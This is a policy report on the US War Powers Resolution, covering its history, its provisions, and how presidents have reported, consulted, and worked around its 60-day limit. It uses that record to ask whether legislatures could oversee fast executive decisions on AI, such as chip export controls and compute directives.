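# Can legislatures check fast executive decisions on advanced AI? Evidence from the War Powers Resolution

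## What does the War Powers Resolution require, and which AI decisions is it compared with?

The War Powers Resolution is the United States law on sending armed forces into fighting that Congress has not authorized. It requires the president to consult Congress beforehand where possible, report to it within 48 hours, and withdraw the forces after 60 days unless Congress votes to let the operation continue. Congress passed the law in November 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto and has never amended it. Many people call it the "War Powers Act", which was the title of the Senate's bill. Members of Congress also use "war powers resolution" for each measure they bring to a vote on a particular conflict.

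Presidents have both followed and circumvented the War Powers Resolution for more than fifty years, and their record is relevant to decisions about advanced AI. A government can make these decisions in days or hours, and legislators may learn of them late or never. One obvious remedy is to copy the 1973 law by requiring the executive to notify the legislature and then letting the legislature vote. Whether that would work depends on what each clause of the law does and on how closely AI resembles war.

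### Vietnam, Cambodia and the veto

Under the US Constitution, Congress declares war and pays for the armed forces, while the president commands them. In 1950 President Harry Truman intervened in Korea without asking Congress. His secretary of state wrote a legal defense of the intervention without acknowledging Congress's power to declare war, as Anderson (2023) recounts in *The Underappreciated Legacy of the War Powers Resolution*.

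Congress did vote on Vietnam, but in terms so broad that they settled little. The Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964 declared the country ready to take all necessary steps, including armed force, to assist certain nations. Presidents and many members of Congress then cited it as authority for the whole war, according to *The War Powers Resolution* (2019) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

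In March 1969 Nixon authorized the bombing of North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, on condition that it stay secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) puts the total at 3,875 B-52 missions by May 1970. The bombers took off for targets in South Vietnam, and ground controllers redirected them across the border in flight. After each strike the supervisor of the radar crews, Major Hal Knight, burned every paper that showed the true location and filled in the report with the cover target's coordinates. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, briefed a handful of leaders in Congress. The other members had only one sketchy newspaper story to rely on.

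In March 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The department left out every B-52 raid before May 1970. Hearings that July revealed the omitted raids, after Knight, by then a civilian, had written to a senator. The committee also released a top-secret memorandum from 1969. TIME's *The World* reported that it showed Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had approved the false reporting he denied ordering.

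This history helps explain why Congress wanted the law to require written reports by a deadline. But officials had misled the Senate committee when it asked the right question in March, and a legal duty to report works only if officials report honestly. The threat of a funding cutoff ended the later, open bombing of Cambodia. Nixon, weakened by the Watergate scandal, agreed on June 30, 1973, to stop it by August 15 unless Congress approved more.

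Nixon vetoed the War Powers Resolution that October. In his message, the White House's *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542* (1973), he argued that the automatic 60-day limit and Congress's power to order a withdrawal without his signature were unconstitutional. He also argued that an adversary would put off serious negotiation until the 60 days had run out, and that a deadline might push American forces to escalate to reach their goals in time. He praised the consultation duty, which required him only to talk to Congress and, unlike the provisions he attacked, could not have forced him to end a military action.

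Both chambers overrode Nixon's veto on November 7. The House voted 284 to 135, four votes more than the required two-thirds (Voteview, *93rd Congress > House > Vote 412*). The Senate voted 75 to 18, a proportionally wider margin (Today in Civil Liberties History, *Congress Overrides Nixon Veto*).

### The working parts

In section 2 of the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), a statement of purpose, Congress declared that a president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. Anderson notes that the executive branch soon read this as a nonbinding expression of opinion, because Congress added in section 8 that it did not mean to alter the president's constitutional authority.

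The duties begin with section 3, which requires the president "in every possible instance" to consult Congress before introducing forces into hostilities, and to keep consulting until they leave. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House drafters rejected the view that consulting could mean merely informing. They held that the decision had to be still pending, the president had to take part personally, and members had to be able to give advice and sometimes approval. The statute includes none of these conditions. The House version did name whom the president should consult, the leadership and the relevant committees, but negotiators from the two chambers removed this to allow more flexibility.

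Section 4 contains the reporting duty. Absent a declaration of war, the president must report in writing within 48 hours in any of three situations:

- forces enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
- forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, other than for supply, repair or training;
- new deployments substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

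The House drafters explained "substantially" by example. Doubling an embassy's Marine guard from five to ten would not count, but President Kennedy's increase in military advisers in Vietnam from 700 to 16,000 would have.

Every report must cover the circumstances that made the deployment necessary, the constitutional and legislative authority for it, and its estimated scope and duration. The president must also give Congress further information on request and update it at least every six months while the operation lasts. But only the hostilities category starts the 60-day clock, so a president can send a report that is on time and looks complete while leaving it unclear whether the clock is running.

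Much therefore depends on the word "hostilities", which Congress did not define. The House drafters chose it over "armed conflict" because they thought it was broader. They meant it to cover confrontations in which nobody had fired yet but there was a clear and present danger of fighting. Anderson writes that members could not agree on anything more concrete, which left the executive branch to interpret the term. As a result, the president is the first to decide whether the president's own duty applies, and that decision is often final.

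Section 5(b) sets the 60-day limit. The count starts when the president submits a hostilities report or when one was due, whichever is earlier, so under the text of the law a president cannot delay the deadline by failing to report. After 60 days the president must end the use of force unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorized the operation, has extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the country. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying in writing that the troops' safety requires the extra time while they withdraw.

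Unlike most laws, which let an executive action continue until Congress musters the votes to stop it, this clause ends the action unless Congress votes to continue it. The Senate committee called the limit "the heart and core" of its bill. Nixon objected to this feature in the White House message, saying that a future Congress could handcuff a president "merely by doing nothing and sitting still." Some readers have since taken section 5(b) as permission to fight for 60 days for any reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) finds that reading hard to reconcile with section 2 and with Congress's statement in section 8 that the law grants the president no new authority. It describes the 60 days as mainly a period in which Congress may authorize what would otherwise be unauthorized.

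Section 5(c) lets Congress act sooner. At any time during unauthorized hostilities abroad, the two chambers can pass a concurrent resolution directing the president to remove the forces.

A concurrent resolution is a measure that both chambers pass but do not send to the president. The president therefore cannot veto it, and lawyers generally hold that it lacks the force of law for the same reason. A legislative veto, such as Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution, is a provision in a statute that lets one or both chambers vote to cancel an executive action without the president's signature. By the early 1980s Congress had written legislative vetoes into hundreds of statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). The Supreme Court held them unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

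A joint resolution goes to the president just as a bill does. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* explains that Congress can use one to approve or disapprove an executive action before it takes effect. A joint resolution of disapproval blocks the action only if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. An override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and successful overrides are rare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. When a joint resolution of approval is required, the action may not begin, or may not continue, until Congress has passed one.

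If every senator votes, a president facing disapproval can continue the action with the support of 34 senators, however the House votes, while a president who needs approval must win a majority in both chambers. The War Powers Resolution contains something like each design. Its 60-day limit works much like an approval requirement, and section 5(c) is a form of disapproval.

Congress has used section 5(c) in the war with Iran. President Donald Trump began sustained strikes there in February 2026 without authorization from Congress. In June the Senate voted 50 to 48 to adopt a measure to end the war, which the House had already passed. ABC News, in *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), called the measure symbolic and quoted the White House's view that it had "no significance." The measure was a concurrent resolution, as DeCamp (2026) noted in *Senate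 Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com.

Sections 6 and 7 set expedited procedures so that such votes can happen. Most bills in Congress die without a vote, usually because a committee never takes them up. Expedited procedures get around this by setting deadlines for the committee and then for the whole chamber. Section 6 applies them to measures that would authorize a war, on a timetable that fits inside the 60 days, and section 7 applies them to concurrent resolutions that would end one. After the 1983 ruling, Congress added a separate fast track for joint resolutions to remove forces, but it applies only in the Senate. Expedited procedures secure a vote without determining its result, and each chamber can still waive or ignore them, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* (2003).

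Section 8(a) bars presidents from claiming authority for war as loosely as the Tonkin Gulf Resolution had allowed. No one may infer authority for hostilities from a treaty, spending bill or any other law unless Congress specifically authorized the use of force in it and stated that it was doing so for the purposes of the War Powers Resolution. Without this rule, a president could answer the 60-day limit by arguing that Congress had approved the war by passing the defense budget. Administrations have never fully accepted the rule. Anderson reports that they treat it as a presumption that other evidence can rebut, arguing that one Congress cannot bind the next.

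### Three kinds of AI decision

The War Powers Resolution covers armed forces, not sales of computer chips or orders to data centers, so this report uses only its design for comparison. In 1973, Congress was worried that a small number of officials could act quickly, with large effects, before legislators had any say. Three kinds of executive decision on AI share this feature.

Export controls on chips are the most familiar of these AI decisions. Companies train and run advanced AI on specialized processors, and the US government decides which of these chips can be exported to which countries. If officials raise the performance ceiling for chips sold to China, companies can ship a product that would have been refused a license a month earlier, while lowering the ceiling can make a lawful sale unlawful the next day.

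A compute directive is an executive order or demand that tells companies what to do with AI chips, data centers, or the training and use of models. A president might declare an emergency after a cyberattack and order a company to report who is renting its processors, halt the training of a new model, or give a government agency a copy of the model.

The remaining kind of decision is the use of AI in military operations. A command might use software to pick out targets in drone footage, with an officer approving each strike, and later stop requiring that approval for some classes of target. The War Powers Resolution could apply directly, but only if the operation as a whole counts as introducing forces into hostilities. Switching from human to machine selection of targets would not by itself require a report.

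### What a reporting law needs in order to work

When Congress imposes a reporting duty, it typically specifies who must report, to whom, by when, and what the report must contain, according to a 2026 Congressional Research Service study. The War Powers Resolution specifies all of these, but Ruhl (2026) concludes in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that it has failed to restrain presidents and works mainly as "a minimal reporting framework." Careful drafting of the report is evidently not enough. For notice to restrain anyone, there must be a trigger, information, a vote and a consequence, each depending on the one before.

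The trigger is the event that starts the duty. If officials can describe their actions in a way that falls outside the statute's wording, the rest of the law does not apply. Cyber operations are the closest existing parallel to AI. Ruhl reports that in 2011 the Defense Department told Congress that cyber operations alone might fall outside the War Powers Resolution because they might not involve introducing armed forces. Any AI statute would need its own trigger word, such as "emergency", "advanced chip" or "autonomous", and officials could make the same kind of argument about it.

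Information means that legislators learn enough from the report to judge the decision while they can still affect it. The Cambodia records failed this test because they were false. A true report can also fail if it is too vague. For example, a notice that the government has "adjusted licensing policy for certain integrated circuits" would meet a deadline, but a senator would learn almost nothing from it about how much computing power was about to leave the country.

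Even a well-informed legislature cannot act unless it can bring a measure to a vote. Chamber leaders who side with the president can decline to schedule one unless expedited procedures apply. Those procedures let a determined minority at least put every member on record.

The consequence is what happens when the vote goes against the executive. The Iran resolution of June 2026 won majorities in both chambers but, in the White House's view, had no effect. Consequences can be political as well as legal. Ruhl, though critical of the 1973 law, grants that it makes presidents use political capital to keep an operation going, and that this has sometimes produced compromises. Anderson goes further and credits the law with real restraint on long ground wars. They disagree largely about how much weight to give to wars that presidents cut short or never started, which leave little trace in the record.

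### Where war and AI differ

Unlike bombers, most of the chips, data centers and models used for advanced AI belong to private companies, so Congress has less power to check decisions about them by withholding money. The threat to cut off funding for bombing Cambodia worked in 1973 because the bombing cost the government money. Ordering a company to stop training a model, or loosening an export rule, costs the Treasury almost nothing. Private ownership also means that a company that dislikes an order can challenge it in court or complain to a friendly senator. But a company that gains from a decision, as a chipmaker does when export rules loosen, has no reason to complain, and one that depends on government contracts may prefer to keep quiet.

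AI decisions are also harder to see than military action. Even when the United States bombed Cambodia in secret, the North Vietnamese knew as soon as the bombs fell. A confidential letter to one cloud provider, a single export license or a software update to a targeting system may leave nothing for a journalist or a foreign government to notice. In war, Congress can often learn the basic facts from the news and the rest from the official report. For many AI decisions, the official report could be the only source, which makes the information step more important than it was for the Resolution's drafters in 1973.

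Presidents who send troops claim a power that comes directly from the Constitution, but they rely on statutes for chip exports and most orders to companies. This gives Congress an advantage, because it can attach conditions to a power it grants. For instance, it can require officials to report a proposed action and then wait a set number of days before taking it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court cited this arrangement with approval in the 1983 decision that struck down the legislative veto. Congress lacks this advantage with military AI, because there the president again acts as commander in chief.

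## Have presidents consulted and reported as the law requires?

Presidents have usually sent Congress the 48-hour report. They have seldom consulted Congress as the War Powers Resolution's drafters intended, by asking for advice while the decision was still open. Most presidents since Nixon have called the law an unconstitutional check on their office but filed the reports anyway (Defense One, 2026). The reports tend to be complete on points that don't commit the president to anything, but they are vague on points that might start the 60-day limit or show when an operation should end.

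### How many reports, and of what kind

The Congressional Research Service counted 115 reports from 1975 to 2004, 136 by about 2012 and 168 by March 2017. The Reiss Center at New York University, which keeps a public database of the reports, has lower counts. Its *Methodology* separates 48-hour reports from the updates that presidents owe every six months, while the Congressional Research Service probably counts both. The center's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) records at least 125 of the 48-hour reports by December 2025. President Trump filed at least six more between January and July 2026, four of them on Iran, which brought the total above 130.

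These totals do not reliably show how often presidents use force. *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (Bridgeman, 2020) found that 66 of the 105 reports filed by the end of 2019 described deployments without hostilities. Many of these concerned evacuations or extra embassy guards. Nixon sent no reports, Carter sent one in four years, Clinton sent 20 in his first term, and Obama sent 22 in his second. Reagan sent only eight in his second term, but all of them involved force against another state.

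Only one report in the 1975–2017 count cites section 4(a)(1), the clause on hostilities that starts the 60-day limit. President Gerald Ford submitted it after ordering US forces to retake the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian patrol vessels had seized in May 1975. By the time he reported, the operation was over and the forces had left the area, so the time limit had no practical effect.

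### "Consistent with the War Powers Resolution"

Later presidents have instead reported "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution. A president who accepted the duty to report might have written "as required by section 4(a)(1)". The chosen wording makes the report look like a courtesy and concedes nothing about whether the law binds the president. Trump used it in September 2025, after US forces destroyed a boat that officials linked to drug trafficking. In a letter quoted by the legal forum Just Security, he told Congress he was writing as part of his "efforts to keep the Congress fully informed".

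The formula also leaves open which of the three reporting triggers applies, and the law does not require the president to specify one. Reagan used this ambiguity in 1987 and 1988, when the US Navy clashed repeatedly with Iran while escorting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Todd Buchwald, a former State Department official whom Bridgeman quotes, writes that the wording preserved a "nominal level of uncertainty" about whether the 60 days had begun.

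Leaving section 4(a)(1) out of a report does not legally stop the time limit from running, but someone then has to establish that a hostilities report was due. Courts have declined to do so, and Congress has done so by statute only once, for Lebanon in 1983. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the time limit has been a major reason why presidents avoid reporting under section 4(a)(1) and why Congress has not insisted that they do.

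### What the New York University researchers found

For every unclassified 48-hour report, the Reiss Center's researchers recorded the stated purpose, the legal authority claimed, the expected and actual duration, the forces and enemies involved, and any casualties mentioned. They also judged which trigger applied and how clearly the president had said so. Because the meaning of "hostilities" is disputed, they used the executive branch's narrow interpretations wherever they could. Their count of hostilities reports is therefore probably lower than it would be under the standard Congress had in mind in 1973.

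| Feature of the report | Number out of 105 (to the end of 2019) |
|---|---|
| Hostilities or imminent hostilities, as coded | 38 |
| Section 4(a)(1) named | 1 |
| President's constitutional authority alone cited | 97 |
| Specific duration given | 29 |
| Duration left open until the mission ends | 68 |
| No duration given | 8 |

Presidents nearly always gave a purpose and a legal basis, and only two reports cited no domestic authority. Presidents rarely predicted how long an operation would last. Of the 29 reports that gave a specific duration, 24 described operations that had finished within the 48 hours allowed for reporting, so only five contained a forecast. Presidents usually wrote that it was not yet possible to predict the precise duration and that the forces would leave once they had done their job.

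Bridgeman acknowledges that the length of an operation can be hard to estimate two days after it starts, but she points out that the Defense Department generally plans for such contingencies and should know more than it tells Congress. The law does not require the next report for six months, which is four months after the 60-day limit would have expired. Of the 38 hostilities reports, 21 concerned operations that lasted more than a day or two, and 20 of those gave Congress no usable estimate of when the fighting would stop.

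A president can also satisfy the requirement to describe "circumstances" with very little detail. On January 3, 2026, US forces bombed air defenses and other targets in Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that killed roughly 75 to 80 people. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* contrasts the operation with Trump's report to Congress, which arrived on time two days later and described "targeted and limited military strikes". The Reiss Center's *Report 20260105A* (2026) shows that coders had to infer from the text that the hostilities trigger applied.

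### Missing and late reports

Nobody can reliably count unfiled reports. The Reiss Center examined a sample of unreported operations drawn from Congressional Research Service lists, which are not exhaustive. Bridgeman found that in the vast majority of these cases none of the reporting triggers applied, at least in the executive branch's view, which sometimes relied on inventive interpretations.

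In early 1981 the Reagan administration increased the number of military advisers in El Salvador, whose government was fighting guerrillas, and had authorized 54 by mid-March. It never filed a report. The State Department reasoned that the advisers would stay away from combat and were not "equipped for combat," since they would carry only sidearms for self-defense. Members of Congress sued, and a judge ruled that Congress would have to settle the question itself. In 1983 the House rejected a proposal to cap the advisers at 55 unless the president reported any increase, but the administration kept to 55. From August 1983 thousands of US troops took part in exercises in Honduras, next to Nicaragua, whose government the United States opposed. Reagan did not report these either, saying they were routine training.

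The clearest case of delayed reporting came in the Persian Gulf in 1987. An Iraqi missile killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* in May, and the secretary of state sent Congress a report that did not mention the War Powers Resolution. Over the summer, two ships in the American operation struck mines and a US fighter fired two missiles at an Iranian aircraft, but the administration did not report these incidents. Regular reports began only in late September, after further clashes and growing concern in Congress. The Reagan administration was sometimes inconsistent even when events were nearly identical. It reported a clash with Libya in 1986 but not the shooting down of Libyan jets in 1981 and 1989.

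Presidents have been even laxer about the six-monthly updates. The Reiss Center found none from before the Clinton administration, even though Reagan had sent peacekeepers to the Sinai on a mission that outlasted his presidency. Since 2004, presidents have covered all continuing operations in a single report twice a year. The executive branch holds that authorized deployments need no 48-hour report, so when a president considers an operation already authorized, these updates are often the only notice Congress gets under the War Powers Resolution. On that view, the more broadly a president reads an old authorization, the fewer 48-hour reports he has to file. Presidents have reported much of the fighting against armed groups since 2001 in these updates.

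### The duty Congress added in 2023

In December 2023 Congress used the annual defense authorization act to add a reporting duty without amending the War Powers Resolution. The provision, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, requires a report within 48 hours of any attack or hostilities involving US forces, whether they are attacking or defending themselves. Including self-defense answered administrations' familiar suggestion that troops who come under fire and shoot back have not been "introduced" into hostilities, so no report is due.

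The new report must give the date, place and duration of the incident, the parties and forces involved, the legal authority, and the number of combatant and civilian casualties. It goes to the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees. The president does not have to send one if he has reported the incident under the War Powers Resolution within the same 48 hours, or if he told Congress beforehand that the forces were operating under specific statutory authorization. President Joe Biden delegated the reporting duty to the secretary of defense in February 2024.

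This duty is better drafted than the one from 1973, because an event triggers it and casualty figures are harder to report vaguely than "scope". But a report under it does not start the 60-day limit, and Congress set no penalty for failing to send one.

The war with Iran tested the new duty in the spring of 2026. US forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship on April 19, during a ceasefire, and exchanged fire with Iranian forces in early May. If the administration regarded these as new incidents, it owed Congress new reports. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) found that as of May 8 the administration had filed none publicly, though it may have sent some to the committees in confidence.

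Public reports resumed in June. The Reiss Center's *War Powers Resolution Reporting Project* lists reports dated June 12, June 29 and July 10, on strikes that began on June 9, June 26 and July 7. Going by those dates, each report came three days after the first strike it covered, slightly past the deadline. The law sets no penalty for reporting late.

### Consultation

Ford set one pattern in 1975 by having aides notify congressional leaders before the evacuations from Vietnam and the *Mayaguez* operation. His administration held that this satisfied the law. The prevailing view in Congress was that he should have sought members' opinions and weighed them before deciding.

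President Carter set a precedent in April 1980, when he sent forces to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling Congress. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had just written to the secretary of state requesting formal consultations. Shortly before the raid, Carter outlined plans for a rescue to the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, but did not say that the operation had begun. His administration argued that a rescue was not an act of force against Iran and that the mission depended on total surprise. Frank Church, the committee's chairman, replied that the president could not decide alone whether consultation was possible, though the statute does not specify who makes that decision.

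According to Anderson, later presidents have mostly followed Ford's or Carter's example, with occasional fuller discussions. Reagan offered US naval protection to Kuwaiti tankers in March 1987 before raising the idea with Congress. The Defense Department reported that consultations began after Kuwait had accepted, by which time a member who objected was asking the president to break a promise to a foreign government. In 1988, Reagan met congressional leaders before US forces struck an Iranian oil platform. George H. W. Bush told leaders about the 1989 invasion of Panama a few hours before it began.

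Presidents now usually give notice by telling the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. This practice comes from the law on covert action, which lets a president limit notice to these eight. Jacobson (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the administration told Republicans but not Democrats before the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

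The Trump administration told nobody in Congress before the Venezuela operation in January 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the mission depended on conditions that officials had checked night after night, so he could not have told members it might happen "at some point in the next 15 days", according to The Washington Times (2026). Trump said that "Congress has a tendency to leak", according to Michigan Public's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who received his first call at 4 a.m., defended the decision, arguing that gathering the Gang of Eight during the December holiday would itself have raised alarm, according to The Washington Times (2026).

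Eight weeks later, the administration gave some legislators advance notice of its strikes on Iran. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight on Iran for an hour on the Tuesday before the February 28 strikes, then phoned them shortly before the attack and reached seven, according to Michigan Public's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026). The armed services committees were notified after the strikes had begun. The administration had trusted at least seven legislators with advance word of a much larger operation, and the operation still went ahead. This weakens the claim that notice is impossible whenever secrecy matters, although Rubio's point about a raid that might come on any of fifteen nights has some merit.

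It is harder to say whether the Iran briefing counts as consultation. Rubio briefed members while they could still have objected, but the House drafters had wanted the president to take part in person. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained afterward that Trump had acted without seeking authorization. Semafor judged that the strikes showed how small a role Congress now has in military decisions. But section 3 is worded so loosely that Anderson finds it hard to say that even merely notifying Congress would clearly violate it.

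### Do presidents report because it is cheap?

Anderson argues that the executive branch has taken the reporting duty seriously. It has never denied that Congress can require these reports, and nearly all the missing ones fall under some legal interpretation it had put forward, however generous. An administration that thought the duty empty would have little reason to offer such interpretations. Presidents have also volunteered information the statute does not require. Of the 105 reports Bridgeman studied, 61 gave enough detail to identify a basis in international law for the operation, though Trump's first administration did not follow this practice.

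The less flattering explanation is that presidents obey the reporting requirement because they lose little by doing so. If so, they would be less candid when candor could constrain them, and the record looks much like that. Ford cited the hostilities clause when it could no longer affect him. Presidents forecast durations mainly for operations that were already over. They have a much worse record on consultation, which could delay a decision or expose it, than on reporting. Reporting can even help them. Past administrations sent a new report after each clash to support the argument that each was a separate event with its own 60-day limit.

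The explanation that presidents comply when doing so constrains them little fits more of the evidence, but the resulting reports are still useful. Congress could calculate from Trump's report of March 2, 2026, that the 60-day limit on the Iran war would expire on May 1. Bridgeman could show that presidents relied on their own authority alone in 34 of the 38 hostilities reports only because they had put that claim in writing. A reporting duty by itself gives a legislature a dated acknowledgment that an action has begun and the legal ground the executive claims for it, but no say in the decision and little idea of how long the action will last.

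A similar duty to report compute directives would probably produce similar documents, in which officials describe an order to halt a model's training, cite the statute they relied on, and give the duration as "until the threat has passed". Bridgeman identifies two gaps in the 1973 law. An AI statute could close them by requiring officials to state which trigger applies and to report again before any time limit expires.

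Unfiled reports would be a harder problem. Congress could argue about the advisers in El Salvador because the State Department had announced them, and about the Gulf because ships were hitting mines. If officials decided that a confidential order to a data center did not require a report, members might never know to ask for one.

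## How have presidents continued past the 60-day limit?

Presidents who wanted to fight for longer than 60 days have argued that the limit did not apply to them, usually by interpreting the undefined word "hostilities" to exclude their own operation. They have seldom claimed a right to ignore the limit, which would have contradicted the government's own lawyers. In 1980 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, accepted that Congress could generally impose a 60-day limit, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*.

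### The 1975 definition and Lebanon

In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser wrote to Congress that hostilities meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces," and that imminent hostilities meant a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. The first definition is much narrower than the House drafters' explanation of 1973, which covered confrontations in which nobody had fired yet. Read literally, the 1975 wording excludes an armed standoff, and perhaps also the bombing of people who cannot shoot back. The second definition is broader, because troops can be at serious risk during a lull in the fighting.

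Just Security objects that the executive branch tried to veto the law and then, after Congress overrode the veto, supplied its own definition. That is a good reason to prefer the drafters' explanation. But the drafters put their explanation in a committee report, and Just Security concedes that Congress would have been in a stronger position if it had put a definition in the statute.

Congress has overruled a president's interpretation by law once. President Reagan had sent more than 1,000 Marines to Lebanon for what his administration described as noncombat duty. Hostile fire killed and wounded some of them in August 1983, yet the administration still appeared to deny that they had entered hostilities. Congress passed a law that declared the 60-day count had begun and authorized the mission for another 18 months. Reagan signed it but questioned the declaration in a separate statement. In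 *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, published in Executive Functions, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, calls this a rare victory for Congress.

Congress established that the president does not have to be the one who decides when the 60-day count starts. But it needed Reagan's signature to do so, and he got about nine times as long as the 60-day limit would have allowed.

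### Kosovo and the argument from funding

In March 1999 President Bill Clinton joined other NATO governments in bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. A measure to authorize the air war failed in the House on a 213–213 tie. In May Congress passed a spending bill that paid for the operation, and the bombing lasted 78 days in all. Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress, by paying for the campaign, had authorized it to continue past the 60-day limit.

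This argument does not depend on what "hostilities" means. Its weakness is that section 8(a) bars inferring authority for war from a spending bill, though administrations have never fully accepted that rule. Anderson notes that some federal judges have also treated spending bills as authorization, or at least as evidence that Congress did not oppose a war.

A senator who thinks a war is illegal may still vote to fund it because troops in the field need ammunition, and government lawyers can then count that vote as consent to the war. In response, Congress has recently added disclaimers to some defense bills stating that they do not authorize hostilities.

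### Libya and the argument from low risk

President Clinton's administration argued in 1993 that fighting in Somalia did not trigger the limit because it was not "sustained", according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. President Obama's lawyers took that idea much further in 2011, when US aircraft were still bombing Libya as the 60 days ran out.

The Office of Legal Counsel thought the operation counted as hostilities. Obama took the opposite view, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended it before the Senate. Koh called the term an "ambiguous standard" and relied on four limits taken together:

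- The United States had a supporting role in a NATO mission that carried out a United Nations resolution.
- American forces had little exposure to harm, with no ground troops and no effective threat to aircraft.
- The absence of ground troops also kept the risk of escalation low.
- American strikes were confined to air defenses and to particular targets hit by drones.

A long and destructive air campaign could meet most of these conditions. Two of them concern the danger to Americans and the chance of a wider war, and none depends directly on how many people the bombing kills. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by John Kerry, a Democrat like Obama, rejected the argument and approved a text that described the Libya operation, including drone strikes, as hostilities. The text never became law, unlike the Lebanon measure.

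Trump's second administration used a similar argument in November 2025 for its attacks on boats it linked to drug trafficking. An unnamed official told The Washington Post that drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, so the boats' crews could not endanger any American. Just Security points out that Trump had reported the first such strike to Congress in September. No US forces had entered a foreign country, so the hostilities clause was the only reporting trigger that applied. The administration had apparently treated the same kind of attack as hostilities about two months earlier. If its later argument stands, a military that relies on uncrewed systems could fight indefinitely without reaching the 60-day limit.

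### Separate incidents

A president can also admit that hostilities took place but argue that they have ended. Under this argument, any later fighting is a new event with a new report and a new 60-day limit. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing". A president who ordered strikes every three weeks and reported each round would never reach the limit.

The Reagan administration first used the method during the clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, sometimes telling Congress after an exchange of fire that it considered the matter closed. This went on for at least ten months. The US government later argued nearly the opposite at the International Court of Justice, where Iran challenged US attacks on its oil platforms. To show that its force was proportionate, the United States asked the court to consider a "recurring pattern of attacks" by Iran, not just the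 incident immediately before each American strike.

Obama filed almost weekly reports on airstrikes against the Islamic State in August and September 2014. His administration then argued instead that the strikes were covered by the authorization Congress had passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so the 60-day limit did not apply. President Biden again filed separate reports between October 2023 and January 2024, when US forces struck Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria that had attacked American troops.

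The theory is sound for unconnected events. It would make little sense, for example, to add the days of a hostage rescue in March to those of an embassy evacuation in another country in October. The theory is much weaker when both sides expect to go on fighting. Anderson observes that earlier presidents generally used it only for actions they could plausibly present as independent, with no clear expectation of further action.

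### Defensive missions at sea

The reporting clause applies when US forces "are introduced" into hostilities. Government lawyers argue that a president does not introduce a warship into hostilities by letting it return fire when it is attacked while sailing lawfully in international waters. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, which summarizes a May 2026 discussion among Finucane, Bridgeman and Anderson, traces the idea to a 1980 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel. The Reagan administration used this reasoning for its tanker escorts in the Persian Gulf, and the Biden administration used it for its operations against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking shipping.

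Some version of this must be right, since a sailor under attack cannot wait for Congress. But the president chooses where the ships go. A patrol that happens to come under fire is different from a convoy sent through a strait because the other side is shooting at ships there. The statute also covers situations where involvement in hostilities is clearly imminent.

### The Iran war of 2026

Several of these arguments arose together in the war with Iran. US strikes began on February 28, and Trump reported them on March 2, which made May 1 the sixtieth day. He ordered a ceasefire on April 7. On April 13 the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 the destroyer USS *Spruance* fired into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, before Marines boarded and seized it.

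As the deadline approached, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested to a Senate committee that the 60-day count could "pause or stop" during a ceasefire. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) quotes Trump's May 1 letter: "The hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated." He wrote that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7. He did not invoke the 30-day extension for a safe withdrawal, and NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, noted that he did not say forces were leaving the region. He also told Congress that the threat from Iran remained significant.

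Trump's March report had kept to the customary "consistent with" wording, but in this letter he gave a date on which hostilities began, effectively conceding that the 60 days had started.

On May 4 the administration launched Project Freedom, an operation with 15,000 service members to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Hegseth called it "separate and distinct" from the earlier campaign, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said US forces would shoot only if shot at first. These descriptions match the theories of separate incidents and defensive missions. US forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats on the first day. Trump suspended the operation on May 6, and the next day US aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the coastal city of Bandar Abbas. An American official said the strikes did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*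 (2026).

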